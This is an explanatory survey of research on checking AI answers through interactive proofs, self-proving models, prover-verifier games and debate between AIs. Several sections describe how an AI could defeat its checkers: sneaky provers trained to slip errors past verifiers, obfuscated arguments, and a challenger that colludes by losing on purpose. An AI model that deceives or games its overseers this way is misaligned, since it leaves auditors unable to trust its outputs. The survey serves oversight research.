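The method networks use for these tasks may not work for large primes either. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) argues that transformers, the networks behind most language models, learn modular multiplication by essentially the same method as modular addition. The discrete logarithm links the two by writing each number as a power of a fixed base. Modulo 13, for example, 5 is 2⁹ and 3 is 2⁴. Adding the exponents gives 2¹³, which equals 2 modulo 13, as does 5 × 3 = 15. A network can learn the exponents of 112 numbers one by one, but for the prime 2⁶¹ − 1 it would have to learn more than 10¹⁸.

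Polynomials add to the difficulty. *Computational Algebra with Attention* (2025) trained transformers to multiply two to four short polynomials over a field with seven elements. It cites several studies that found symbolic tasks over finite fields hard to learn, and a theoretical result that even parity (whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s) is hard to learn.

*Geometric Generality of Transformer-Based Gröbner Basis Computation* (2025) discusses how transformers also compute Gröbner bases, a standard form for systems of polynomial equations, less accurately over finite fields than over the rational numbers. It suggests that training examples with rational coefficients cover the possible problems more densely. *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers* (2025) also reports significant challenges with modular exponentiation.

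Some researchers combine neural networks with exact algorithms. *From Symmetry to Invariance* (2026) trained one network on all 64 products in a field with eight elements and another to multiply matrices of bits by vectors. It then used both networks to multiply in unfamiliar representations of the field, with an ordinary algorithm doing the matrix inversions this required.

Ordinary code, which today's language models can write and run, can even do all the arithmetic. This partly answers Wäldchen's question of whether a better approach could avoid learning polynomial coefficients. But the code must still do exponential work. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a sum-check protocol in which the honest prover's table of values starts with 2ⁿ entries for n variables and halves after every round. A trained network would be more useful for finding one of the shortcuts described earlier, such as a compact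 decision diagram or a short program for the player's moves.

### Self-proving models

Wäldchen does not appear to have carried out the project. His note reports no results, and it is not the subject of any paper on his bibliography page, *Stephan Wäldchen*, which runs to March 2026. A paper he published in 2022 involves reinforcement learning and Connect Four, but it is about methods for explaining a network's decisions.

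The nearest experiment is in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024). They call a model *self-proving* if it gives an answer and then convinces a fixed verifier that the answer is right. The model's *verifiability* is the probability that the verifier accepts the model's answer and proof on an input drawn from a stated distribution. If the verifiability is β and the verifier accepts wrong answers with probability at most s, the model's answers are correct with probability at least β − s.

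The soundness part of this guarantee holds for every input, but verifiability is an average over inputs. A model with a verifiability of 96 per cent may therefore fail on every input of some rare kind, in which case the user gets no usable answer but isn't misled. Amit and colleagues require verifiability only on average because a trained model cannot be expected to match the honest prover perfectly, and a prover that deviates even slightly may fail to convince the verifier.

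Relying on an average success rate is a bigger weakness in games, because the opponent helps choose the positions. If an AI can prove its claims in 96 per cent of ordinary positions, an opponent might steer play towards the rest.

Amit and colleagues propose two ways to train such models. In *transcript learning*, the trainer collects conversations in which the verifier accepted an honest prover's answers. The model then learns to reproduce the prover's side, one token (a word, digit or other small unit of text) at a time. They prove that this works under certain assumptions if the number of examples N satisfies

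N ≥ 4C²B₁²B₂²/ε².

Here C is the maximum number of tokens in the conversation, B₁ limits the size of the model's weights, B₂ limits how sharply its outputs change with the weights, and ε is the permitted failure rate. The theorem also assumes that the probability of reproducing the transcripts is a concave function of the weights, which is generally false for deep networks. Still, the factor C² suggests that long proofs take much more training to learn. The answer and proof in the experiment below take about a dozen tokens. The tic-tac-toe protocol would need well over a thousand numbers, so the bound would rise more than 10,000-fold with everything else equal.

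Transcript learning needs a source of conversations that the verifier accepts. The trainer can run the honest prover if the protocol is *doubly efficient*, meaning that the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier does far less work than the prover. The trainer can also generate a solution first and build a problem around it, but the model may then learn patterns specific to the generator. For a game that nobody can solve, neither source is readily available.

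The second method, *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback*, doesn't need honest transcripts. The model answers a program that plays the verifier, and whenever the verifier accepts, the trainer adjusts the weights to make every token of the model's answers more likely. On average, these adjustments point in exactly the direction that increases verifiability. But the model learns nothing from rejected attempts, so it has to succeed sometimes from the start. The network that completes one tic-tac-toe proof in 1,160 would have very little to learn from. Amit and colleagues suggest starting with transcript learning and leave open whether this method always converges.

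### The greatest-common-divisor experiment

The task was to find the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers up to 10,000 and prove the answer. For 212 and 159, the GCD is 53. The proof consists of two more numbers, 1 and −1, which satisfy 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53. The verifier checks this equation and that 53 divides both 212 and 159. Any common divisor of 212 and 159 must also divide 53, so none can be larger than 53. A wrong answer has no valid proof, so the probability that the verifier accepts one is zero.

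Amit and colleagues trained small transformers with 6.3 million parameters from scratch and tested them on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

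After plain transcript learning, the model gave the right answer without a valid proof in more than a third of cases.

Verifier feedback narrowed the gap slowly, over four million training steps that took more than a month on one graphics processor. The paper gives the starting point as 40, 48 or 60.3 per cent in different places, but reports the result as 78 to 79 per cent throughout.

The model did much better when it learned to write out some intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the classical method for finding the GCD, before giving the proof. Each run took about 75 minutes. The models also proved answers for pairs that needed more steps than the training examples showed, so they did more than copy the method. Writing numbers in a base with more prime factors had a smaller effect, raising the success rate by a few percentage points.

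This is good evidence that a network can learn to satisfy a sound verifier, but the task was much easier than proving a game plan. An ordinary computer can find the proof quickly. The proof was also a single message to a verifier that asked no questions and used no random numbers, so the experiment doesn't test whether a network can answer hundreds of unpredictable questions without an error. Each kind of claim also needed its own model and hand-built verifier. Hammond and Adam-Day, in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, expect the approach to scale better if the verifier learns too.

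### Later training against proof checkers

Training with automatic feedback has since become common. According to Paradise's lecture *Self-Proving Models* (2026), developers of language models began adopting a version of it, called *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards*, in November 2024. Paradise adds that the verifiers "have rarely been provably sound". For example, comparing a model's final answer with a known solution is enough for training but gives no guarantee on a new problem. He lists as an open problem whether one model could learn to satisfy a whole class of verifiers, including ones it has not trained with.

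Formal mathematics is the main exception. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to find proofs in Lean by reinforcement learning, and in 2024 it contributed to a silver-medal-level score on the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Similar training for software is less developed. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) calls reinforcement learning against program verifiers "newer and thinner" than other work with checkable rewards. It notes that training can stall when rewards are nearly all-or-nothing. It also lets a separate audit of the finished program overrule the verifier, to guard against models that game the check. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) recommends an approach close to transcript learning. Software around the model helps it split up tasks and repair failed proofs, and the successful attempts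 then become training examples.

None of these projects trains a network to answer a verifier's random questions over several rounds. The closest to a game plan is *Learning Provably Correct Distributed Protocols Without Human Knowledge* (2026), which trains a system to design rules by which several computers can reach agreement even if some of them crash and messages get lost. The failures act like an opponent, because the rules have to work whichever failures occur. After each round of training, a checker tries every starting state and every permitted pattern of failures. Any case it finds in which the rules break down appears more often in later training, and the system outputs a design only after it passes the complete check. With n computers and x possible starting states for each, there are xⁿ combinations of starting states to try, so this exhaustive search needs more computation than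 Wäldchen's auditor could do.

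## Training the verifier together with the AI

A fixed verifier needs exact rules to check against, and most tasks don't come with any. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day give the example of an AI that writes programs on request. Some of the requirements are written in plain English, and others are left unstated because any programmer would take them for granted. They assume that nobody can practically rewrite such a request as a formal specification. The auditor then has no formula to turn into polynomials, but she may have programs that she already knows to be correct or faulty. Researchers who favour a learned protocol would use these examples to train a strong prover and a weaker verifier together, so that the verifier learns what to ask and what to accept.

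### The prover-verifier game

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, set this up as a game. The verifier sees a yes-or-no problem x and a single message z from the prover, and gives each answer a probability. Training rewards the verifier for being right. It rewards the prover whenever the verifier leans towards "yes", whatever the truth is. If y is the correct answer and p(y | x, z) is the probability that the verifier gives it, each network tries to make its own loss small:

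- Verifier's loss: the average of −log p(y | x, z)
- Prover's loss: the average of −log p("yes" | x, z)

The prover therefore has an incentive to help the verifier when the correct answer is "yes" and to deceive it when the correct answer is "no". Training is meant to lead the two networks to a protocol that is complete and sound. Whether they have an incentive to reach one depends on which network commits first, meaning it fixes a strategy that the other can then adapt to.

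Suppose the prover commits first and half of the correct answers are "yes". If the prover's messages reveal the truth, the verifier will learn to read them and might give "yes" a probability of 99 per cent when "yes" is correct and 1 per cent when it isn't. The prover's average loss is then about 2.3, using natural logarithms. If the prover sends noise instead, the verifier can do no better than give "yes" a probability of 50 per cent every time, and the prover's loss falls to 0.69.

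If the verifier commits to its check first, the prover will adapt to exploit any flaw in it. The verifier therefore does best with a flawless check, if it can carry one out. The prover can then do no better than send a real proof whenever one exists. Anil and colleagues proved that if the verifier also has to commit before it sees the problem, the equilibria of this version are exactly the complete and sound protocols. Having the verifier commit first matches the definition of soundness, under which the prover may know the verifier's whole procedure.

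When the verifier and the prover commit to their strategies at the same time, every complete and sound protocol is still an equilibrium, but some equilibria are useless. For example, if the verifier ignores all messages and the prover sends nonsense, neither gains by changing its strategy alone.

Computing a verifier-first equilibrium directly takes a lot of computation, so Anil and colleagues trained the networks alternately and then tested the result. In one experiment, each problem was a ten-by-ten picture of red and blue squares that contained a single plus sign, and the prover claimed that the plus was blue. The verifier could look at only part of the picture. The prover learned to send the verifier the location of the blue plus, or of the most convincing patch if there was no blue plus.

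They then froze the verifier and attacked it in two ways, by training the prover further and by directly optimising the numbers in the message. The verifier still accepted all true claims. It rejected every false claim in the first attack and 99 per cent in the second. A verifier trained with a prover that always wanted to help accepted every false claim. (The paper's table labels these rejection rates "precision", but its caption calls them specificity, which is the only reading that fits a verifier that accepts all true claims and scores 0.)

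### Legible solutions to school mathematics

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues applied the idea to language models at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They used models from the GPT-4 family and tested them on grade-school word problems, which are easy for current models. The experiment is still useful because it also measured how well people could check the results.

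OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) starts from a side effect of ordinary training. When the team rewarded a model only for correct final answers, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less optimised ones.

The team's alternative repeated these steps over several rounds:

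1. Train a small verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. Train the prover by reinforcement learning in two roles, which it takes on according to its instructions. As the "helpful" prover it earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier rates highly. As the "sneaky" prover it earns them for incorrect solutions that the verifier rates highly.
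3. Add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, reset both networks to their original weights and start again.

The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder to spot. In one example from late in training, two flatmates have to paint 1,150 square feet with paint that covers 400 square feet per gallon. The solution's only error is giving 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three and each pays $100 instead of $75.

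In the main human study, 75 contractors made about 16,000 judgements. They became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions from round to round, and by the end these were as easy to judge as the original model's. However, OpenAI reports that the method improved accuracy in solving the problems only half as much as training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*. In a pilot study, ten contractors became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, but they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

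In the main runs, the verifier was trained with about a thousandth of the compute used to train the prover. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. When the two models were the same size, the verifier did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues cannot rule out that better settings would have helped, but the failure at a ten-thousandth suggests that a learned verifier, unlike the one in the sum-check protocol, can be too weak for its prover.

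Another problem is that a verifier can score well without checking anything. Under a different reward, the helpful and sneaky provers developed such distinct styles that a very small network could tell them apart throughout training. Since most sneaky solutions were wrong, a verifier could do well by recognising the style instead of looking for mistakes. High accuracy during training is therefore weak evidence that the verifier has learned to check proofs.

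Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid the tax, which they put at 60 per cent accuracy against 80. They first trained a solver purely for correctness. They then used reinforcement learning to train a translator to rewrite the solver's work so that a small learned verifier could check it. The translator had to keep the solver's answer, even if it was wrong. A sneaky translator, which was told the right answer, argued for a wrong one. The test set had 1,024 grade-school problems:

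| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover trained in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The tax almost disappeared, and the sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. But Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They also acknowledge that the single prover may have done badly partly because it could not reason before writing its proof.

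The same division of labour could suit games, with a strong engine choosing the moves and another network proving that they work, but the proof would not take any less computation.

### Neural interactive proofs

In all these games, the prover sends one message and the verifier asks no questions. Hammond and Adam-Day (ICLR 2025) compared this setup with protocols that let the verifier ask questions. The table uses their short names for the protocols. One of them, the Merlin–Arthur classifier ("mac"), comes from earlier work by Wäldchen and others.

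| Protocol | Provers | What the verifier does | Problems it could check with ideal players |
|---|---|---|---|
| adp, the game of Anil and colleagues | One | Reads one message | NP |
| mac | One helpful, one hostile | Reads one message without knowing who sent it | MA, which is NP with a randomised verifier |
| debate | Two with opposed goals | Follows an argument over several rounds | PSPACE |
| nip | One | Asks questions over several rounds | PSPACE |
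| mnip | Two with the same goal who cannot communicate | Cross-examines them | NEXP, where certificates may be exponentially long |

Two other protocols add a zero-knowledge requirement to nip and mnip. The last column shows what the format allows with a prover that has unlimited computing power and the best possible polynomial-time verifier. Trained networks may fall far short of this.

Anil and colleagues' theorem assumes that there is a perfect verifier, one that never accepts a false claim. Interactive proofs are powerful because they allow a small chance of error, since any problem with an error-free verifier of this kind is already in NP. Hammond and Adam-Day argue that once errors are possible, the equilibria of the original game no longer match the valid protocols. The losses in that game are averages, so a verifier can gain by doing better on common problems even if it does worse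 on rare ones.

Their own game, nip, uses worst cases instead. Let ε_c be the verifier's worst-case probability of rejecting a true claim, and ε_s its worst-case probability of accepting a false one. The verifier tries to minimise ε_c + ε_s, while the prover tries to minimise ε_c − ε_s. A protocol is valid if ε_c + ε_s is less than 1 even when the prover does its best to get false claims accepted. The theorem is that, if the problem has a valid protocol, the valid protocols are exactly the approximate equilibria in which the verifier commits first.

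"Approximate" is a loose standard here. The proof sets the tolerance so that a pair of strategies qualifies exactly when its errors sum to less than 1. A protocol that rejects true claims 40 per cent of the time and accepts false ones 50 per cent of the time would qualify. The auditor could still use it by running it 1,000 times and accepting the claim if the protocol accepted it more than 550 times. Both errors would then fall below 1 per cent. But this works only if the errors come from the verifier's random choices. If a verifier network accepts some false claim every time, ε_s is 1 and repetition doesn't help.

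The theorem gives training a target that is hard to reach, partly because ordinary training minimises the average loss. A verifier that fails on only one problem in a million can still have a worst-case error of 1. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that training on averages is enough under certain conditions, one of which is that the verifier's error rate changes only gradually between similar problems. Games are unlikely to meet this condition, because moving one piece by one square can turn a won position into a lost one. Programs are little better, since in the code experiment described below, a correct program and its faulty version differed by a median of seven characters.

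They also propose adding a third network that searches for problems on which the verifier fails. This leads to the same equilibria, but only if that network can produce any possible problem along with its correct answer.

Training must also account for how the prover will react to each change in the verifier. The exact calculation involves inverting an enormous matrix of second derivatives, so in practice one has to approximate. The experiments used simpler training methods that don't aim directly at the equilibrium in the theorem. In their conference slides for *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day say that these equilibria are challenging to reach and that training algorithms still need much improvement.

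The first experiment used 10,000 pairs of graphs with 7 to 11 points each, and the prover claimed that the two graphs in a pair were the same. Writing out how to renumber one graph's points to match the other's would prove this, but each message could name only a pair of points. The verifier's network had two layers for analysing graphs and the prover's had five, so the verifier could not detect some differences by itself. With nip, the verifier learned to classify the test pairs almost perfectly. The other protocols brought no improvement.

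This is largely because of the task. A verifier can pick a random point in one graph and ask the prover for its counterpart in the other. In adp the verifier cannot ask questions, and with two provers this strategy is harder to learn. In the experiment, though, weak verifiers that could not solve the task alone gained the most from learning to question a prover.

The second experiment was closer to the example of programs written to order. It used 4,877 programming problems, each with a correct solution and a copy in which a language model had inserted a subtle bug. OpenAI's GPT-4o served as the provers and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Over eight rounds, Hammond and Adam-Day fine-tuned both models on the conversations that had earned them a reward. With nip and mnip, the verifier was about 11 per cent more accurate than one trained without a prover.

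That comparison makes the protocols look somewhat better than they are. The verifier trained alone had learned to reject almost everything, because its training data included only cases that it had judged correctly. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of its guesses with the true answers during training, its accuracy rose considerably, while the accuracy of the interactive protocols changed little.

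They also looked for systematic failures by running each test case ten times and counting the cases the verifier got wrong every time. Most protocols had clearly fewer of these than the verifier trained alone, and mnip had the fewest. Correcting the training method reduced the number further for every protocol. This count indicates worst-case performance better than average accuracy does, but it covers only the programs in the test set and the provers used.

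### From tested provers to all provers

Soundness must hold against every possible prover, but an experiment can test only some of them. Suppose a trained prover tries 10,000 times, independently, to convince the verifier of false claims, and fails every time. The auditor can then be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such attempts would succeed. That bound may not hold for a different prover, or for the same prover after another week of training, whereas the sum-check protocol's error bound holds for every prover.

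Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers against finished verifiers and counted the training steps until an attack succeeded. After the first round of training, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier about a hundredth the size of the prover. Against one a thousandth the size, two of the three kinds of attack kept succeeding until the fifth round. These figures measure how much training an attack needs, but they don't show that an attack with more training would fail. Kirchner and colleagues say there is no simple way to test a verifier against all sneaky provers, even within one model family. Anil and colleagues also acknowledge that their verifier might accept false proofs that are merely hard to find.

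Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model can serve as a checker in their protocol only if its chance of passing a false claim is bounded for every strategy the prover might use. Good average performance isn't enough, because it can hide systematic errors that a prover could exploit. For example, language models that act as judges are known to favour answers for their length or their position in a list.

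Asking more questions does not help a verifier that knows too little to see what is wrong. *Trust but Verify* (2026) tested language models that questioned each other without special training. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the verifier's decisions were informative in chemistry and physics. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, the answers it accepted were hardly more accurate than those it rejected.

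Kirchner and colleagues reply that the verifier only has to withstand the kind of system the auditor wants to trust, meaning one of a certain size and architecture, trained in a certain way, rather than every conceivable prover. This is a reasonable standard for honest mistakes, because a model that is trying to help is unlikely to happen to find a misleading argument that provers failed to find in thousands of steps of deliberate attack. It is much less reassuring if the AI may be working against the auditor. Such an AI needs only one false argument that works, and it may be more capable, or have more time to think, than any prover used in training.

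Hammond and Adam-Day do not claim that their method meets the higher standard, and they write that it should not be understood as guaranteeing safety in its current form. They also point out that the training teaches a powerful model to mislead a weaker one, and that this skill might carry over to misleading people.

Learning can be combined with proof by training networks to discover a protocol that a person then analyses. Anil and colleagues mainly wanted to use the game to discover protocols. In the plus-sign experiment, the networks arrived at a simple rule in which the verifier looks where the prover points and accepts if there is a blue plus. No message can make that rule accept a false claim. The trained verifier followed the rule only approximately and accepted 1 per cent of false claims under direct attack, so an auditor would do better to run the rule herself than to rely on the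 network.

For game plans with explicit rules, the auditor already has a sound protocol, but the honest prover often lacks the compute to run it. Training might find a protocol that needs less compute for a particular game, which is probably the most useful role for a learned verifier here. The training would need positions whose true value is already known, such as those in Connect Four or on small Hex boards. The auditor would still need a proof that the learned protocol is sound before she could trust it on an unsolved game.

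## Human judgement inside the game, and the case for two competing AIs

For many plans, no formula settles whether the player has won. Suppose the game is a contract negotiation. The players take turns making offers, under fixed rules about who may propose what and when the talks end. The player wins if her client is content with the final contract, which only the client can decide. The claim "the player can force a win" still has the form ∃x₁ ∀y₁ … φ(x₁, y₁, …), but φ now includes a question to a person. Complexity theorists treat such a person as an oracle.

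### Why the polynomials fail

The polynomial protocol breaks at its last step, because the verifier needs the value of φ at random elements of the field and a person cannot judge a position where Ann's move is 5. In the bit-picking game, replace the rule that Ann wins if the bits differ with the client's verdict J(x, y), which is 0 or 1 for each of the four final positions. At x = 5 and y = 3, the polynomial that agrees with her verdicts has the value

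8J(0,0) − 12J(0,1) − 10J(1,0) + 15J(1,1).

The verifier would have to compute this number from real verdicts. None of the weights is zero modulo 13, so she needs all four verdicts. In the 20-turn game, which has 80 bits, she would need 2⁸⁰ verdicts.

A cleverer protocol with one AI would not help in general. Suppose the AI has supplied a program for the player's moves, which leaves ten billion lines of play, and claims that the client would accept the contract at the end of every line, when in fact she would reject exactly one. The AI can send the same messages that an honest AI would send if the client accepted them all. The verifier can discover the lie only by asking about the one bad contract, and a thousand questions have a one in ten million chance of including it.

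*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that IP = PSPACE becomes false once computations may consult a black box, or oracle. Fortnow and Sipser constructed an unusual oracle for which it fails, but Richard Chang and colleagues proved in 1994 that interactive proofs also fall short of PSPACE with probability 1 when the oracle is chosen at random.

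A result relativises if it still holds when every party can consult the same oracle. The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, says that "to be relevant to AI safety, an interactive proof result must relativize" (quoted by Chen and colleagues).

The team calls this rule a heuristic, with caveats. It has not defined exactly when a result fails to relativise. Someone may find a useful application that breaks the rule, which the team would welcome, because methods that do not relativise are often stronger. The rule applies only where something like a human does the verifying, so it is no objection to using Wäldchen's proposal for Connect Four. Satisfying the rule is also not enough, because a shared oracle represents what people can and cannot judge, but not what the AIs cannot work out.

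### Playing out the disputed line

In a debate about a game plan, one AI, the proposer, defends the plan and another, the challenger, attacks it. They play a single game, in which the proposer makes the player's moves and the challenger makes the opponent's. The judge then asks the client about the contract the game ends with, and her answer decides the debate.

The proof that this reaches PSPACE with any oracle is short:

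1. If the claim is true, there is a first move such that, for every reply, there is a second move, and so on until φ is true. The proposer can make these moves and wins whatever the challenger does.
2. If the claim is false, there is a reply to every first move, and so on, that ends with φ false. The challenger can make these replies and wins whatever the proposer does.
3. The judge evaluates φ once, at a real final position, so it does not matter what is inside the black box.
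4. Every PSPACE problem translates into a formula of this kind, with or without an oracle. In the other direction, polynomial memory is enough to find the result of best play in any such debate, as in any game of polynomial length.

In the bit-picking game with the original rule, the proposer might claim that Ann can win, then play 1 for her. The challenger plays 1 for Bob. The judge sees two equal bits and rejects the claim after looking at only one position, whereas the polynomial's value at x = 5 and y = 3 depended on four positions.

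The judge can handle random events by rolling the dice in front of both AIs. According to *Class Description*, an entry in an online catalogue of complexity classes, a judge with competing provers can still decide exactly the problems in PSPACE when the judge's randomness is public. The judge may have to watch several games to tell a high chance of winning from a low one.

A debate about a game is just the game, so the judge learns only that the proposer beat this challenger. That shows the position is winning only if the challenger played perfectly. If the player's real opponent is stronger than the challenger, a plan can win the debate and fail in use. In the sum-check protocol, by contrast, the verifier almost always rejects a false claim, even though it cannot play the game.

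### Games without a limit on their length

Competing provers can also settle some games that last too long for any protocol with a single prover. Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian studied refereed games, in which a judge exchanges messages with two opposed provers and can hide each prover's messages from the other. In 1997 they proved that with polynomially many messages these protocols can decide every problem in EXPTIME, including generalised chess with no limit on the number of moves.

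The debate needs secrecy. If both AIs saw every message, it would be a polynomial-length game with no hidden information, so it could decide only problems in PSPACE.

Feige and Kilian's result does not help when the client decides who has won. *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* traces their method to the arithmetisation of Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, which needs explicit rules. If we model the client's judgement as an arbitrary oracle, *Class Description* gives only half of the result, that refereed games decide nothing outside EXPTIME.

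Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found a way around this in 2020 with *cross-examination*. The judge and the debaters may question several copies of the same AI, none of which sees what the others were asked. This extends debate to NEXP, which contains EXPTIME, and it works with any oracle.

When a game has no limit on its length and the client judges the final position, the proposer's copies answer questions about one enormous table. The table lists whether the player can still win from each position with each number of moves remaining. As with the altered table earlier, a random check would almost never find the entry that breaks the rules, so the challenger names it. The judge then asks separate copies for that entry and for the entries one move later, and consults the client if the position is final. Every question concerns a real position, but the judge has to keep the copies isolated,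 as with ResCertify.

### Debate between AIs with limited computing power

The proofs so far allow both debaters unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed *doubly-efficient* debates, in which the honest side needs only polynomial time even if the dishonest side has no limit. The proposer claims to have carried out a long computation correctly, and some steps of the computation depend on human judgement. One version works by repeated halving:

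1. The proposer states what the computation's memory contained at the halfway point.
2. The challenger chooses the half that contains a mistake.
3. They repeat this with the chosen half until one step remains, and the judge checks that step.

Debating a computation of a billion steps takes about 30 rounds. The number of questions to the person stays constant however long the computation is. Cross-examination makes the debate even simpler, because the proposer writes out the whole computation, the challenger points to one step, and the judge checks only that step.

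For a game plan, this greatly reduces the client's work but not the AI's. The honest proposer needs on the order of T log T steps to defend a computation of T steps, so it must be able to run the computation itself. Given a program for the player's moves in the 20-turn game, a proposer could play through all ten billion lines and predict the client's verdict on each contract. The client might have to judge only the one contract that the challenger disputes. A 40-turn game has 10²⁰ lines, too many for the proposer to play through.

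The theorem also assumes that both AIs can predict human verdicts perfectly, which the paper acknowledges may overestimate their ability. Another version allows for people who do not always give the same answer. The proposer states the probability that a person would answer yes, for instance a 3/4 chance that a reader would find a clear flaw in a particular medical study. The two AIs then jointly pick a random number that determines which answer the computation uses. If the challenger disputes the probability, the judge puts the question to many people and compares the share who answer yes with the stated probability.

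The number of people the judge needs depends on K, which measures how sensitive the outcome is to the answers. If no answer's probability changes by more than δ, the outcome's probability must change by less than Kδ. The judge then needs on the order of K² answers.

K is often large. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if all of its 1,000 clauses pass, and a reader is certain to pass each one. If the probability of passing each clause falls from 1 to 0.999, the probability that the whole contract passes falls from 1 to about 0.37, so K has to be more than 600. The judge would then need hundreds of thousands of answers, far more than one for each clause.

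The constants are also large, so a constant number of human answers can still be impractical. The published protocol uses 192d² log 100 answers, where d is 150K rounded up. With natural logarithms, this is about 20 million answers even when K is 1. The team also verified the theorem in Lean with different constants, and a more careful analysis could presumably reduce them further.

### How much of the debate the judge has to read

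*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's effort by the number of bits she reads. Suppose a circuit with m logic gates could decide from the complete record which side won. The proposer writes down the output of every gate, and the challenger names a gate whose stated output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes log₂ m bits, and then three more bits: its output and its two inputs.

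If debate can decide a problem efficiently, m is polynomial in the input length n, so the judge reads on the order of log n bits. The problems that a judge can decide by reading so few bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a short extra hint that depends only on the input's length. If the answer depends on every bit of the input, the judge has to read at least log₂ n bits, and choosing at random which bits to read lowers this minimum by at most about three bits.

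For an input of a million bits, the judge has to read at least about 20 bits (log₂ of a million). The upper bound depends on the circuit, but it is still very small, at 63 bits, for a circuit with 10¹⁸ gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the judge reads around 20 bits regardless of how hard the problem is, but that figure is only the minimum.

The debaters, who have unlimited computing power in this theorem, do the rest of the work, and the proposer's record may be as large as the circuit. The paper leaves open how the count changes when the debaters are limited or when the judge has to consult people about their values. Unlike a program checking one gate, which needs no context, a client has to read a contract before judging it.

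### Objections to two AIs

Chen and colleagues object that debate requires two equally capable AIs, both with a reason to compete, and that one of them must tell the truth. They find the last condition particularly worrying. Irving, Christiano and Amodei had themselves noted that debate depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute.

These conditions are hardest to guarantee in the case Wäldchen is concerned about, where the AI may be working against the auditor. The challenger would probably be a similar system, perhaps a copy of the proposer. If both wanted a bad plan accepted, the challenger could lose on purpose, and the record would look like a fair defeat. Supporters of debate can answer that training rewards each AI only for beating the other. This reward gives the AIs a reason to compete, but the auditor has to trust that the training worked, which a sound protocol for one prover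 doesn't require.

Equal ability is not enough either, because of what Barnes called the *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020. A dishonest AI can quickly produce an argument with a flaw that an honest AI would need exponential time to find. Suppose a game's rules contain the product of two large primes, and the opponent can win only by naming one of them. The proposer falsely claims that the player wins. Anyone can quickly confirm that the number is not prime, so a winning reply must exist. But the challenger cannot find it, names a wrong number and loses the debate.

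Such a flaw in a game plan is sometimes harmless, because an opponent that is no better at factoring would lose as well. It is dangerous when the opponent has more computing power or inside information. For example, an opponent that chose the two primes already knows the winning reply.

Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem only for computations that the honest side can run in full. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras went further in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). They treat a plan as a set of steps that can call on human judgement, and consider claims with a proof that someone could check in a limited number of such steps. The proposer breaks a claim into sub-claims, and the challenger estimates how likely each one is to be true, without having to find the false one. An honest debater can then win with about as much computing power as its opponent, if small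 errors in the sub-claims do not change the conclusion.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, identify two weaknesses in this protocol. First, its guarantee holds only on average over many questions. Second, for each dishonest proposer there is a challenger that beats it, but that challenger's strategy may depend on the proposer's in complicated ways, which makes training harder. They designed a new protocol to remove both.

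### Arguments that do not depend on a single step

Their example is a claim that counts as true if most of the 99 published studies in a field are sound and support it. Suppose the proposer says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so the proposer is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A challenger that picks one of the 66 at random has at least a 17/66 chance, about 26 per cent, of finding one of these errors. If the proposer had said that only 50 did, a single error would be enough to overturn the claim, and a random pick might have only a 2 per cent chance of finding it.

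The protocol forbids fragile arguments. *Fractional block sensitivity*, a quantity from complexity theory, measures the fragility. Each sub-claim i gets a weight tᵢ ≥ 0, chosen so that every set of errors that would reverse the conclusion has total weight at least 1. The sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. In the example, a weight of 1/17 for each of the 66 studies is enough, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If the conclusion requires all of n sub-claims to be true, each needs a weight of 1, so ρ is n.

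Each round has three steps:

1. The proposer divides the current claim into sub-claims and says which are true.
2. The challenger calculates the sensitivity. If it exceeds an agreed limit ρ, the proposer loses.
3. Otherwise the challenger picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and the next round deals with that sub-claim.

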